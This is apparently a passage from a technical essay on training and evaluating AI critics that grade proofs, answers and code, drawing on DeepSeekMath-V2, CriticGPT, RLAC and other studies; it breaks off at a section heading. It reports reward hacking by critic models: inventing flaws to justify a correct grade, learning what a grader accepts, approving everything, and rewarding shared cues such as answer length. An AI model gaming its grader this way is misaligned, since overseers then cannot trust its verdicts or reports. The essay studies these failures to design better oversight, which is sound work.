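Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found a worse problem when they trained a critic of mathematical proofs at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Experts had graded each proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it had a fatal error. The critic had to summarise the flaws it found and predict the experts' grade. As long as it kept to the required format, its reward was

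verdict reward = 1 − |predicted grade − expert grade|

A critic that predicts a grade of 0.5 for a proof with a fatal error gets a reward of 0.5, and one that predicts 1 gets no reward. The reward doesn't depend on the flaws the critic lists, so a critic can predict the right grade for a flawed proof, invent flaws to justify it and still get the full reward.

To close this loophole, Shao and colleagues had experts grade critiques as well, and trained a meta-verifier to predict those grades. The meta-verifier asks whether the flaws in a critique exist and whether they justify the predicted grade. The critic's new reward was

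reward = verdict reward × meta-verifier's grade for the critique

On proofs set aside for validation, the average grade the meta-verifier gave the critic rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The critic predicted the experts' grades as accurately as before, so scoring only its verdicts would have shown no change.

However, the meta-verifier that supplied the reward also measured the gain. Some of the rise may come from the critic learning what this grader accepts, including false objections that it fails to catch. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found that a model that graded critiques became less accurate as training changed the critic, unless the researchers kept updating the grader. New expert grades for critiques from before and after the change would show whether this happened with DeepSeek's critic, but Shao and colleagues don't report any.

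The grading instructions also require the meta-verifier to accept the analysis in a critique that reports no flaws, even if the proof has obvious errors. A critic trained on the meta-verifier's grade alone could therefore score well by approving everything. Multiplying the two rewards prevents this when a proof has a fatal error, since a critic that approves it gets 0 × 1 = 0. When a proof has only a minor error, a critic that approves it still gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, while one that predicts the right grade for an invented reason gets 1 × 0 = 0.

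That order makes sense if people have to trust the critic's objections. But it also lets the average grade rise when the critic drops objections it is less sure of, including some true ones. The 0.96 means the meta-verifier rarely rejects the critic's objections, but it doesn't measure how many real flaws the critic misses.

Shao and colleagues used the same idea to train a solver to criticise its own proofs. When the solver wrote a proof and assessed it in one go, it tended to rate the proof correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws. So they made 24% of its reward depend on the self-critique and 76% on the proof. A solver with a worthless proof gets nothing for rating it correct and up to 0.24 for accurately describing what is wrong. Experts who graded the final model's proofs found that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.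 This is independent evidence that the whole system works, but it doesn't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

Kong and colleagues compared two critics in a way that avoids the shared-grader problem. They trained one on verdicts alone and the other on grades from a meta-verifier that compared the critic's critiques with expert notes. They then scored only the verdicts, on 94 held-out proofs labelled by experts.

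| Training | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 23.9 | 61.5 |
| Verdict only | 67.3 | 34.5 | 66.4 |
| Verdict and reasons | 72.1 | 33.9 | 69.0 |

Rewarding the reasons seems to have improved the verdicts too. But the test has only 94 proofs, and if about half are flawed, the higher hit rate comes from two or three of them. Training data mattered more. When Kong and colleagues added about 1,200 repaired proofs to a training set of mostly flawed proofs, balanced F1 rose by 12.7 points.

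### How verdict-only training changes the reasons

Wang and colleagues compared two rewards on a different task, choosing the better of two answers. They trained two sizes of Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3 and changed only the reward. The first reward was 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. The second multiplied this by a score for how well the critic's list of reasons matched the experts' list.

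The score for reasons is average precision, which depends on the order in which the critic lists its reasons. For each reason that matches one from the experts, the method calculates the share of reasons up to and including that one that match. It adds up these shares and divides by the number of expert reasons. If the experts gave four reasons and the critic matches two, with the matches first and second on its list, it scores (1/1 + 2/2) / 4 = 0.5. If the matches come third and fourth, it scores (1/3 + 2/4) / 4, or about 0.21.

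The table shows the effect on rationale consistency, the average share of the experts' reasons that a critic recovers.

| Training | HelpSteer3 comparisons | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2505 | 0.2385 |
| Verdict only | 0.2108 | 0.1677 |
| Verdict × reasons | 0.3718 | 0.2526 |

Training on verdicts alone made the critic's reasons worse than they were before training. The two versions earned almost the same verdict reward throughout training, so a developer who monitored only that reward would not have noticed the decline.

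The measurement is more independent than DeepSeek's, because a Qwen model supplied the reward for reasons and DeepSeek-R1 graded the results. But both models compared the critic's reasons with lists of human reasons, so some of the gain on HelpSteer3 may come from learning what its experts tend to mention. The creative-writing results fit this explanation, because they come from different annotators and the combined reward raised rationale consistency there by only 0.014 over the untrained model. Outside the training data, the main benefit of the combined reward was to prevent the loss that verdict-only training caused.

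A verdict reward is the same for good reasons and bad ones, so it isn't obvious why there should be a loss. Wang and colleagues suggest that careful checking takes effort and has little effect on the reward, so training favours easier cues that lead to the right verdict about as often. The critics' reasons support this. Before training, the critic praised one answer without comparing it with the other in 17.76% of them. After verdict-only training, that rose to 61.97%, and the critic may have been picking a winner first and then looking for ways to justify the choice.

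With the combined reward, one-sided praise fell to 0.05%. This is less impressive than it looks because GPT-5 was told to keep only problems with the answers when it turned the experts' comments into lists. Praise could therefore rarely match a list item, and it pushed the reasons that did match further down.

One of the paper's examples shows how wrong a critic's reasons can be. A user wanted to stop futurize, which converts old Python code to a newer version, from adding certain import lines. Response A recommended an option that doesn't stop this, and Response B recommended one that isn't in the documentation. The critic trained on verdicts alone wrongly praised A for using the correct option, while the critic trained with the combined reward objected to both options.

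Some scores are low only because the critic made true remarks that the experts didn't list. For example, the verdict-only critic noticed that a response had misspelt Valencia as "Valcia".

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* describes a similar change in vocabulary. A critic trained only on verdicts used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques, while one also trained on human critiques used 4,436. The verdict-only critic favoured words such as "comprehensive" and "clear", and the other used "incorrect" and "unusable" more often.

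Wang and colleagues call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term that usually implies a hidden goal. The critics learned a shortcut that the reward allowed, and nothing in the experiments suggests that they had a hidden goal.

The combined reward also produced better verdicts than the verdict reward alone. On JudgeBench, the smaller model scored 79.1 rather than 70.0, and the larger model scored 82.0 rather than 75.7. On RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice subtle errors and aren't swayed by differences in style, the gains were 3.1 and 2.2 points. Both benchmarks have answer keys, so these gains don't depend on anyone's grading of the reasons.

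Wang and colleagues then used the larger critics to train a chatbot and tested it on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult requests.

| Critic that supplied the reward | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 41.1 |
| Trained on verdict only | 19.1 | 62.0 |
| Trained on verdict × reasons | 21.2 | 69.1 |

Most of the improvement occurred whichever critic was used. The difference between the two critics is clear for creative writing but within the margin of error on hard prompts. The benefit was largest in creative writing, where the critic's own reasons had hardly improved but the rival critic's had become much worse.

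### Rewarding the improvement

A developer can also reward the critic when the solver's revision is better than its first attempt. The genuine razor critique would then get a higher reward than the coupon critique, without anyone having to list the flaws.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) defines a reward of this kind for tasks without a checkable answer. A judge compares the original with the revision without seeing the critique, and gives 1 if the revision is better, 0.5 if they are about equal and 0 if it is worse. An irrelevant critique can earn 1 if the solver improves its work anyway.

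Improvements that would have happened without the critique are a serious problem when measuring a critic but a smaller one when training it. Training compares critiques of the same work, and these improvements raise all their rewards equally on average, which adds noise but doesn't favour bad critiques. The comparison doesn't stop a critic from learning to solve the problem itself and put the answer in its critique, because such a critique does lead to better revisions.

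The same study defines another reward, for which the judge also sees the critique and checks whether it identified a real weakness and whether the revision fixed it. This should exclude most lucky improvements, but it again requires a reliable grader of reasons.

Rewarding a critic only for improving the solver's answers also seems to neglect its verdicts. *Critique-RL* concludes from its experiments that a critic needs training in both judging answers and helping the solver. It also tested the critics' advice separately by supplying the correct verdicts. The critic trained on both still did better than critics trained in other ways, so practice at judging answers appears to have improved its advice too.

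*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) reported a similar result with critics of web pages. On one benchmark, revised pages scored 40.5 with a critic trained on verdicts and 38.0 with one trained on improvement. On a second benchmark, the critic trained on improvement did better, with 34.6 against 33.2. A critic trained on both signals did better than either.

### Adding or multiplying the rewards

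A developer who wants to count both the verdict and the reasons has to decide how to combine them. The table shows four possible critiques of the wrong razor answer, with 1 point for a right verdict and 1 point for sound reasons.

| Critique | Verdict only | Reasons only | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Incorrect", because the second pack is free | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| "Incorrect", because the solver forgot the coupon | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
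| "Correct", although the second pack is free | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Correct", because $6 is the right total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues got critiques like the third one when they rewarded critics only for their reasons. The critics' verdicts no longer agreed with their reasons, because the verdict had no effect on the reward.

Adding the rewards gives the best critique the highest score, but it can still encourage the coupon critique. Suppose a critic writes one genuine critique, five coupon critiques and two of the last kind. The average sum is 7/8, so the coupon critique, which gets 1, is slightly above average and training makes it more likely. Multiplying the rewards instead gives the coupon critique 0, which is below the average of 1/8, so training makes it less likely.

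A weak critic learns nothing from the product when none of its eight critiques is genuine, because they all get 0. With the sum, it would at least have learned to reject the answer.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compromises by giving critics 0 for a wrong verdict, 1 for a right verdict, and a bonus on top of the 1 when the reasons also match a human critique. Critics trained this way averaged 64.8% on seven test sets, compared with 61.6% for critics trained on the verdict alone. Giving the bonus for wrong verdicts too, which amounts to adding the rewards, lowered the average to 62.8%. In the paper's data, wrong verdicts almost always came with poor critiques, so a bonus there would mostly reward accidental matches.

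The critic trained with the bonus was also more useful. When it chose the best of eight attempts at each programming problem, 86.0% of its choices passed the tests. The verdict-only critic's choices passed 75.0% of the time, slightly less than the 77.1% for a single attempt with no critic. Gemini 2.5 Pro then revised the same starting answers using each critic's comments, and 87.2% of the revised programs passed with the bonus-trained critic, compared with 82.3% with the verdict-only one.

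*EnGRICH* (2026), a later study by another team, also rewards critics for matching points from human critiques and reports consistent gains on seven benchmarks. GPT-5.5 evaluated the quality of the critiques, but a different model prepared the criteria for training.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-M1*, got better results by rewarding the critic's verdict and its marking of the flaw separately than by combining the two rewards. Their critic decides whether an image matches its description and, if not, draws a box around the part that is wrong. The combined version multiplied the rewards for the verdict and the box whenever an image was flawed. The separate version rewarded only the verdict on the original images and added a copy of each flawed image where the critic only had to mark the flaw.

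On ViVerBench, a test of verdicts about images, the separate rewards raised scores slightly, from 0.661 to 0.668 for one model and from 0.671 to 0.680 for another. On a test of finding objects in pictures, the gains were also small, at 0.011 and 0.019.

When the rewards are multiplied, the critic learns about boxes only when its verdict is right. If p is the share of verdicts that are right, the average training signal for the boxes is multiplied by p, and its square by p². The variance of the signal falls to no less than p times its original value, so the ratio of squared average signal to variance falls to at most p²/p = p times what it was. With p = 0.65, the ratio falls by at least 35%. This assumes that whether the verdict is right has nothing to do with how good the box is, which is unlikely to be quite true.

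This result is compatible with the finding that reasons should count only alongside a right verdict, because the critic has no verdict to contradict in the second copies. But separate rewards leave the original loophole open, since the critic still earns the full verdict reward for a lucky guess about an image. The two tests measure verdicts and object-finding separately, so they don't show how often a correct rejection came with the right box.

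### Flaws that a program can check

Boxes have a practical advantage over written explanations, because a program can score them without a grading model. Zhang and colleagues use intersection over union:

box reward = area where the two boxes overlap / total area that they cover

Suppose the correct box measures 4 by 4 and the critic's box is the same size but lies one unit to the right. The two boxes overlap in an area of 12 and together cover an area of 20, so the reward is 12/20, or 0.6.

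To compare boxes with text, Zhang and colleagues trained other critics to explain the flaw in words and used a small language model to check whether the explanation meant the same as the correct one.

| | Untrained | Boxes | Written explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViVerBench score, OmniVerifier-7B | 0.650 | 0.661 | 0.662 |
| ViVerBench score, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.654 | 0.671 | 0.670 |
| Time to compute one reward | – | 0.021 ms | 20.2 ms |

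According to the paper's abstract, boxes outperform written explanations, but the scores are practically equal. The reasons to use boxes are that each training step took about a fifth less time and that there is no grading model for the critic to fool.

A box shows where a flaw is but not what it is. If the description asks for a red cup and the image shows a blue one, a critic could draw a perfect box around the cup because it misidentified the flaw as a missing handle. ProcessBench has the same weakness when it scores critics on finding the first wrong step.

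*RLAC* (2025) scores the content of the critic's objection. The critic names one specific flaw it expects in the solver's work, and an outside validator tests whether the flaw is real. For biographies, the critic picks a fact it thinks is false, and the validator compares it with Wikipedia. For programs, the critic proposes a test it expects the program to fail. If the flaw is real, the critic earns 1 and the solver 0; otherwise, the scores are reversed. Training updates both the critic and the solver.

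The coupon critique would get no reward under this rule, because the validator would find that the solver did subtract the $2. A critique that identified a real flaw no annotator had thought of would get the full reward. The method also needs far fewer checks than testing everything. For eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, it raised the share of correct facts from 0.653 to 0.889 with about 77,000 checks, while a method that checked every fact reached 0.867 with about 439,000.

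The researchers also tried leaving the critic unchanged while they trained the solver, and replacing the validator's answers with random ones. The table shows the results for the smaller model, Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Correct facts per biography | False facts per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
| Critic and solver trained together | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |
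| Critic left unchanged | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
| Random answers from the validator | 19.8 | 12.8 | 0.607 |

The unchanged critic seems to do best by the share of correct facts, partly because the solver trained with it said less. On programming problems, the share of the unchanged critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, as the solver learned to avoid the mistakes that critic looked for. The critic that continued to learn stayed above 39%. The solver trained with it passed 93.3% of the problems in HumanEval and the other solver passed 92.1%, a difference of only two problems out of 164.

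This reward suits a critic whose job is to find errors for a solver to learn from, but it doesn't teach the critic when to approve. The critic always has to name an error, so it earns nothing when the work is sound. As the biographies improved, real errors became harder to find, and by the sixteenth round about 60% of the facts the critic challenged were correct. The critic also earns as much for finding a trivial error as a serious one, and as much for finding one error as for finding them all.

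The results also depend on the validator. When random answers replaced real checks, training left the biographies slightly less accurate than before. Dates can be checked against Wikipedia and programs can be checked with a test run, but many kinds of work have no such source of real answers.

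## Measuring a critic when there is no reliable answer key

Without an answer key, an evaluator can still count how often a critic flags work, but the formula for the flag rate has three unknowns, the base rate b, the hit rate h and the false alarm rate f:

flag rate = b × h + (1 − b) × f

Reviewing more work gives a more precise flag rate, but it doesn't narrow down the combinations of b, h and f that could have produced it. Work from another solver doesn't help either, because each batch adds one equation and one unknown, its own base rate. Even if we know one of the three, the other two can still vary widely. If a critic flags 24% of the work and we know that 20% is flawed, its false alarm rate could be anything from 5%, if it catches every flaw, to 30%, if it catches none.

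The evaluator therefore needs extra information, such as planted flaws, or has to assume something extra, for example that several critics make their mistakes independently.

### Keys with mistakes and gaps

A bad answer key can be worse than none, because it produces precise scores that rank critics wrongly. Suppose a key for 100 answers has 10 wrong labels. A perfect critic disagrees with all 10 and scores 90%, while a critic that makes the same 10 mistakes scores 100%.

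If we know how accurate the key is, we can sometimes correct for its mistakes. Let k be the share of labels that are right and a the critic's true accuracy. If the critic's mistakes have nothing to do with the key's, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

observed score = a × k + (1 − a) × (1 − k)

If the key and the critic are both 90% accurate and their mistakes are independent, the observed score is 82%, and solving the equation for a gives back 90%. For the critic that copies the key's mistakes, the same calculation gives a true accuracy of 112.5%, which is impossible, so the assumption of independence must be false. A critic that shares only some of the key's mistakes would get an inflated but believable figure. This is a risk when a model similar to the critic helped write the labels.

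A key can also omit flaws, even when everything it lists is correct. Suppose a key lists 10 flaws and a critic reports 12. Seven match the key, three are real flaws missing from the key, and two are false. The critic's precision measured against the key is 7/12 (58%), but its true precision is 10/12 (83%). Its recall is 7/10 (70%) against the key and 10/13 (77%) against all the flaws now known, but nobody knows how many others both the critic and the key missed.

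### A critic that rejected nearly everything

*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (Yue and Qu, 2026) shows how much the evaluation of a critic depends on the answer key. Yue and Qu had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, attempt hard geometry problems 16 times each. For 195 problems where at least one attempt reached the right number, they picked one solution with the right number and one with a wrong number. GPT-5.4 then reviewed each solution separately, without seeing the correct answer, and judged whether the given facts supported the reasoning.

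| Solutions | Supported | Refuted | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right final answer** | 12 | 181 | 2 |
| **Wrong final answer** | 0 | 195 | 0 |

This critic is terrible when scored against the final answers, with a hit rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of 93%. It could still be excellent at judging whether the reasoning holds up, because a small model may often reach the right number through unjustified steps. The most common first errors the critic reported were invented relations, such as lines the solver assumed to be parallel, and the use of theorems whose conditions the solver hadn't established.

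Yue and Qu had people check 20 of the critic's verdicts on solutions with right answers. The reviewers agreed with all 12 approvals and with 8 refutations drawn at random from the 179 that the critic made with high confidence. With only 8 refutations checked, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of agreement on refutations goes down to about 68%. Up to 58 of the 179 confident refutations could therefore be mistaken, and anywhere from about 12 to about 70 of the 195 solutions could be sound. The check is good evidence that most of these solutions were poorly supported, but it is too small to show whether 6% or more than a third were sound. If people had agreed with 60 refutations out of 60, the interval would have gone down only to 94%.

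A second model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 33 of the 34 verdicts it reviewed, but it may share the critic's standards or blind spots. Spot checks also can't settle the roughly 12% of refutations that depend on details the written description of the diagram leaves open, such as the order of points on an arc. The solver had only that description too, so the critic can be right that a step lacks support even though the step is true.

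The supplement to the study concludes that the critic labels solutions reliably. This is plausible, but eight checked refutations are too few to establish it. The problems come from a collection that includes solutions validated by a symbolic solver, so a more direct test would be to write those solutions out as ordinary text and give them to the critic. Every refutation would then be a false alarm.

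### Planting the errors

Evaluators can also work in the other direction and measure the hit rate by planting errors. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, did this on a large scale at OpenAI to train and test CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code. The procedure had four steps:

1. A contractor took a program that ChatGPT had written and edited it to introduce a subtle bug.
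2. The contractor described the bug as if they had found it in a code review.
3. The contractor ran an existing critic on the program to confirm that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. If the critic found the bug too easily, the contractor was supposed to plant a trickier one.
4. Contractors compared four critiques of the altered program without knowing who had written them. They rated each from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the planted bug, covered all the serious problems, and invented problems or quibbled, and then gave it an overall rating.

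In one case, ChatGPT had written a function that makes n separate empty lists. The altered version makes n references to a single list, so adding an item to one list adds it to all of them. The altered version would still pass a quick test that only counts the lists.

McAleese and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings and then trained the critic, CriticGPT, to earn high rewards. CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than human reviewers, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Contractors preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs and 63% on code with ChatGPT's own bugs.

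Planting bugs also made the human ratings more reliable. Contractors agreed more about which critique was better when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained only on code without planted bugs did much worse, perhaps because the ratings they learned from were less consistent.

The answer key in these tests covers only the planted bug, so a critic can again score higher by listing more problems. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to include the planted bug, and that models that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones. CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than ChatGPT but many more than people did. People who worked with CriticGPT's critiques invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT alone but more than people working without it. They often deleted its comments but seldom added their own.

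The researchers could adjust this trade-off without retraining the critic. They generated 28 critiques of each program, added a bonus to each critique's reward model score for every passage it commented on, and chose the critique with the highest total. With a larger bonus, the chosen critiques were more complete but made more false claims. The researchers couldn't say which setting was best, because that depends on how false claims affect the people or models that read them, which was too expensive to measure.

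The main assumption behind testing a critic on planted errors is that it catches them about as often as natural ones. McAleese and colleagues doubted this. Their planted bugs were harder to spot and more serious on average than the bugs in their natural set. But the natural set was unrepresentative too, because it contained only bugs that a person had already noticed. Both sets lack the natural bugs that nobody notices, which are the ones people most need a critic to find.

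The assumption has a large effect on any estimate. Suppose a critic catches 80% of planted errors and flags 10% of work known to be sound. If it flags 24% of ordinary work, we can solve the flag-rate equation for the base rate:

b = (flag rate − f) / (h − f) = (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 20%

If the critic catches only half of natural errors, the correct calculation is 0.14 / 0.40, and 35% of the work is flawed.

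CriticGPT also exposed mistakes in an existing answer key. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When it reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When contractors rated "flawless" answers again without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

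The gap is weaker evidence of the critic's skill than it seems, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had objected to, and a persuasive critique may have led some reviewers to give a lower rating. The control described earlier, in which people review the same answers unaided, would show how much the critique added. Even so, the 6% alone shows that the "flawless" label was imperfect.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, with experts' notes on what is wrong. Models made the medical errors unprompted. Experts wrote the flawed solutions to the graduate-level science questions, and models wrote the flawed mathematics solutions. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that introduced flaws are somewhat artificial and may differ from those of, for example, a model trying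 to deceive.

Even a planted error may have no single agreed location. Recchia and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 both the correct and the flawed solution to each science question and asked it to describe the first error. Its description matched the experts' only 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the best critic, which didn't have the correct solution. Some of the critic's apparent misses may therefore be disagreements about where the error begins.

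Another of their tests uses only arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for a faulty reason. The model reads the program and the argument, and has to explain what is wrong with the argument. The best model matched the expert's explanation in 40.1% of cases, and human experts matched it in 26.4%. On the larger set, which also includes arguments for the wrong verdict, the figures were 76.8% and 59.6%. Faulty reasoning seems harder to spot when the verdict is right, or at least harder to explain the way another expert would.

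### Inferring accuracy from agreement

When nobody can plant errors, evaluators can have several critics review the same work and use their verdicts to estimate each critic's error rate. Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to do this for doctors who assess the same patients when nobody knows the true diagnoses, and their method works equally well for critics.

The simplest case assumes that half the work is flawed and that each critic is equally accurate on flawed and sound work. It also assumes that critics make their mistakes independently, so knowing that one critic got an answer wrong tells us nothing about whether another did. Two critics with accuracies a₁ and a₂ then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

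agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂)

Suppose critics A, B and C have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. A and B agree on 74% of the work, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. An evaluator who sees only these three percentages can recover the accuracies. Let c = 2a − 1, which is 0 for a critic that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The formula then simplifies to

2 × agreement − 1 = c₁ × c₂

The three products are 0.48 for A and B, 0.32 for A and C, and 0.24 for B and C. Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the third gives the square of A's value, 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. A's value is therefore 0.8, and its accuracy is 0.9. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. The square root could also be −0.8, which would make all three critics worse than chance, so the evaluator needs other evidence to rule this out.

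Real critics have separate hit and false alarm rates, and the base rate is rarely known. With three critics, that makes seven unknowns, two rates for each critic plus the base rate. Their verdicts can form eight patterns, from three passes to three flags. Because the frequencies of these patterns sum to one, they give seven independent equations, just enough for the seven unknowns. Dawid and Skene's procedure starts with a rough guess about which work is flawed, such as the majority verdict, and uses it to estimate each critic's error rates. It then revises the guess by giving more weight to the critics that look reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

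The method fails when critics share mistakes, as language models trained on similar data may well do. Suppose the three critics are as accurate as before, but B and C now share many mistakes and agree on 80% of the work instead of 62%.

| Critic | True accuracy | Estimate when mistakes are independent | Estimate when B and C share mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 97% |
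| C | 70% | 70% | 82% |

The best critic now looks like the worst, because the calculation treats the agreement between B and C as a sign that they are right. The evaluator can't detect this error from the three agreement rates, since some set of accuracies fits them perfectly. A fourth critic would help, because four critics have six agreement rates but only four accuracies, so the evaluator can check whether the extra rates fit. But the rates can still fit if all four critics share the same mistakes.

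### Rewarding critics for predicting one another

Agreement can also serve as a reward, but rewarding critics simply for agreeing encourages them to report whatever is most common. When the earlier critic, with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, reviews work of which 5% is flawed, most of its flags are false. An equally good second critic therefore has only a 31% chance of flagging the same answer, so the first critic would be rewarded more often for not flagging it.

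Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005 for human reviewers, removes this incentive. It turns each verdict into a forecast of what another reviewer will report and scores that forecast. In this example, the verdict "flawed" becomes a forecast of 31% that the second critic will flag the answer, and the verdict "sound" becomes a forecast of 11%. If the penalty is the squared error of the forecast, a critic that has found a flaw has a lower expected penalty for reporting it (0.21) than for hiding it (0.25), even though the second critic will probably disagree.

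Unfortunately, the evaluator needs the base rate and both critics' error rates to calculate the forecasts, and these are the unknowns we started with. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) developed a way around this for reviewers who each handle many tasks. In its basic form, the reward is how often two critics agree on the same piece of work, minus how often their verdicts match on different pieces. A critic that flags everything earns nothing, because it agrees with its partner equally often in both cases. If the critics' mistakes are independent, the expected reward is

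2 × b × (1 − b) × (h₁ − f₁) × (h₂ − f₂)

Each critic's h − f is Youden's J, and balanced accuracy is (1 + J)/2. An evaluator who pairs several critics with the same partner can therefore rank them by balanced accuracy without an answer key, as long as the partner does better than chance.

This method also fails when critics rely on the same irrelevant cue. Suppose 20% of the answers are flawed. Two perfect critics would earn 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Two critics that ignore the content and flag the longer half of the answers always agree on the same answer and match half the time on different ones, so they earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A language model trained on this reward could learn to report length, or another feature that its partner also detects, instead of looking for flaws, and its reward would increase.

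### Asking the same critic again

A cheaper option is to run one critic several times and reject the work if any run reports a flaw. Suppose a critic has a hit rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 5%. If eight runs were independent, the chance that at least one flags flawed work would be 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%, and the chance that at least one flags sound work would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. If 20% of the work were flawed, precision would fall from 60% for a single run to 41% for eight.

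Shao and colleagues used repeated review to label new proofs for training DeepSeek's critic. The critic reviews each proof several times, and whenever it reports a flaw, the meta-verifier checks the objection several times. An objection counts if most of these checks confirm it. The proof gets the lowest grade that any critique gave it if enough of the critiques with that grade pass the checks. If no objection in any critique is confirmed, the proof counts as fully correct. Proofs that meet neither condition go to experts or are left out.

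The second check is meant to reduce false alarms. If the meta-verifier confirmed 90% of true objections and 10% of false ones, the eight-run hit rate in the example would fall only from 94% to 92%, while the false alarm rate would fall from 34% to about 4%. This calculation again assumes independence.

In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues say that the labels matched expert judgments well but give no figures. If the critic misses a flaw every time, the proof gets the top grade, and the next version of the critic learns from it that such proofs are correct. The proofs without labels are also a concern, because the system couldn't reach a clear result on them.

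Kong and colleagues measured how much repeating a review helps. Their final critic reviewed each proof eight times and accepted it only if it passed all eight times.

| | Flawed proofs rejected | Sound proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 77.0% | 81.4% |
| Eight runs, measured | 85.0% | 79.4% |
| Eight runs, if they were independent | nearly 100% | 19% |

The rule improved the critic modestly, with little downside. But the runs were far from independent. By these figures, eight runs caught about as many flaws as 1.3 independent ones would have. The critic apparently rejects some proofs nearly every time and accepts others nearly every time, so repetition matters only for the few in between. With just 94 test proofs, the exact percentages are uncertain, but not by enough to make independence plausible.

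DeepSeek's results with its strictest rule suggest the same thing. When searching for proofs of competition problems, the system stopped once a proof passed all 64 reviews. If the critic wrongly rejected sound proofs 5% of the time, only about 4% of them would pass 64 independent reviews. Yet every problem that experts judged fully solved had a proof that passed them all. Either false alarms on these proofs were much rarer than 5%, or the critic kept repeating the same verdict. In either case, the 64th approval added much less information than the first.

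### Answers that survive criticism

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether answers are "critique-resilient" instead of trying to establish whether they are true. An answer is critique-resilient if no critic from a given group can raise an objection that a verifier upholds within a fixed budget of effort. The verifier only has to check one specific claim, not understand the whole answer. For instance, checking that a counterexample refutes a lemma may be feasible even when checking a 50-page proof is not.

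The experiment used eight models and 44 areas of mathematics. Each model wrote one question per area, with its own answer. The other models could object to the question or the answer, and a single successful objection disqualified the question. The other models then tried to solve the remaining questions, and the model that wrote each question acted as critic. The critic and the solver could debate an objection for up to five turns each, and then the uninvolved models voted. People decided only when the vote wasn't unanimous.

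Critics objected to 618 of other models' 1,819 answers. The voting models upheld 566 of the objections and rejected 10, and 44 went to people. The resulting ranking of solvers correlated well with scores on conventional tests, such as the 2025 AIME (0.85). The ranking hardly changed when a single weak model, such as GPT-3.5, decided the disputes. This supports the claim that checking an objection is much easier than answering the question.

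If the coupon critique were the only objection to the razor answer, the critique would fail and the wrong answer of 75 cents would count as correct.

The method is therefore much better at ranking solvers than at measuring critics. When an answer survives, either the question was easy, which should raise the solver's rating, or the critic missed an error, which should lower the critic's. The outcome looks the same in both cases. Marro and colleagues considered separate ratings for writing questions and for criticising answers, but merged them because their data couldn't distinguish the two. They suggest that disagreements between critics could partly separate them. If GPT-5.2 makes a valid objection to an answer that GPT-3.5 accepted, it is the better critic of that answer, however hard the question was.

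To estimate how good the critics were, Marro and colleagues used GPT-5.4's verdicts in place of an answer key. GPT-5.4 agreed with the critics 88 to 96% of the time, depending on the critic, and marked 16 to 99% of answers correct, depending on the solver. These figures depend on GPT-5.4's own accuracy, which another grader would have to check, and so on.

Contradictions between surviving answers are firmer evidence. If two answers to the same question are incompatible, at least one of them is wrong, and its critic missed the error. GPT-5.4 found 160 of 3,779 pairs of surviving answers (4.2%) to be incompatible. The rate was 14 to 18% for pairs that included GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of leading models. Marro and colleagues take the lower rate among leading models as a sign that critics miss fewer errors as models improve. It could also mean that leading models make the same mistakes,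 since two identical wrong answers don't contradict each other. The count of contradictions therefore gives only a minimum for the number of missed errors.

Whether an answer survives also depends on the critic, so a stronger critic may later refute an answer that survives today. Marro and colleagues regard this as an advantage because they can run the same questions again with better critics. The approach works only when somebody can demonstrate an error with a short piece of evidence, which rules out much of ethics and policy.

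### Rating critiques when nobody can check the verdict

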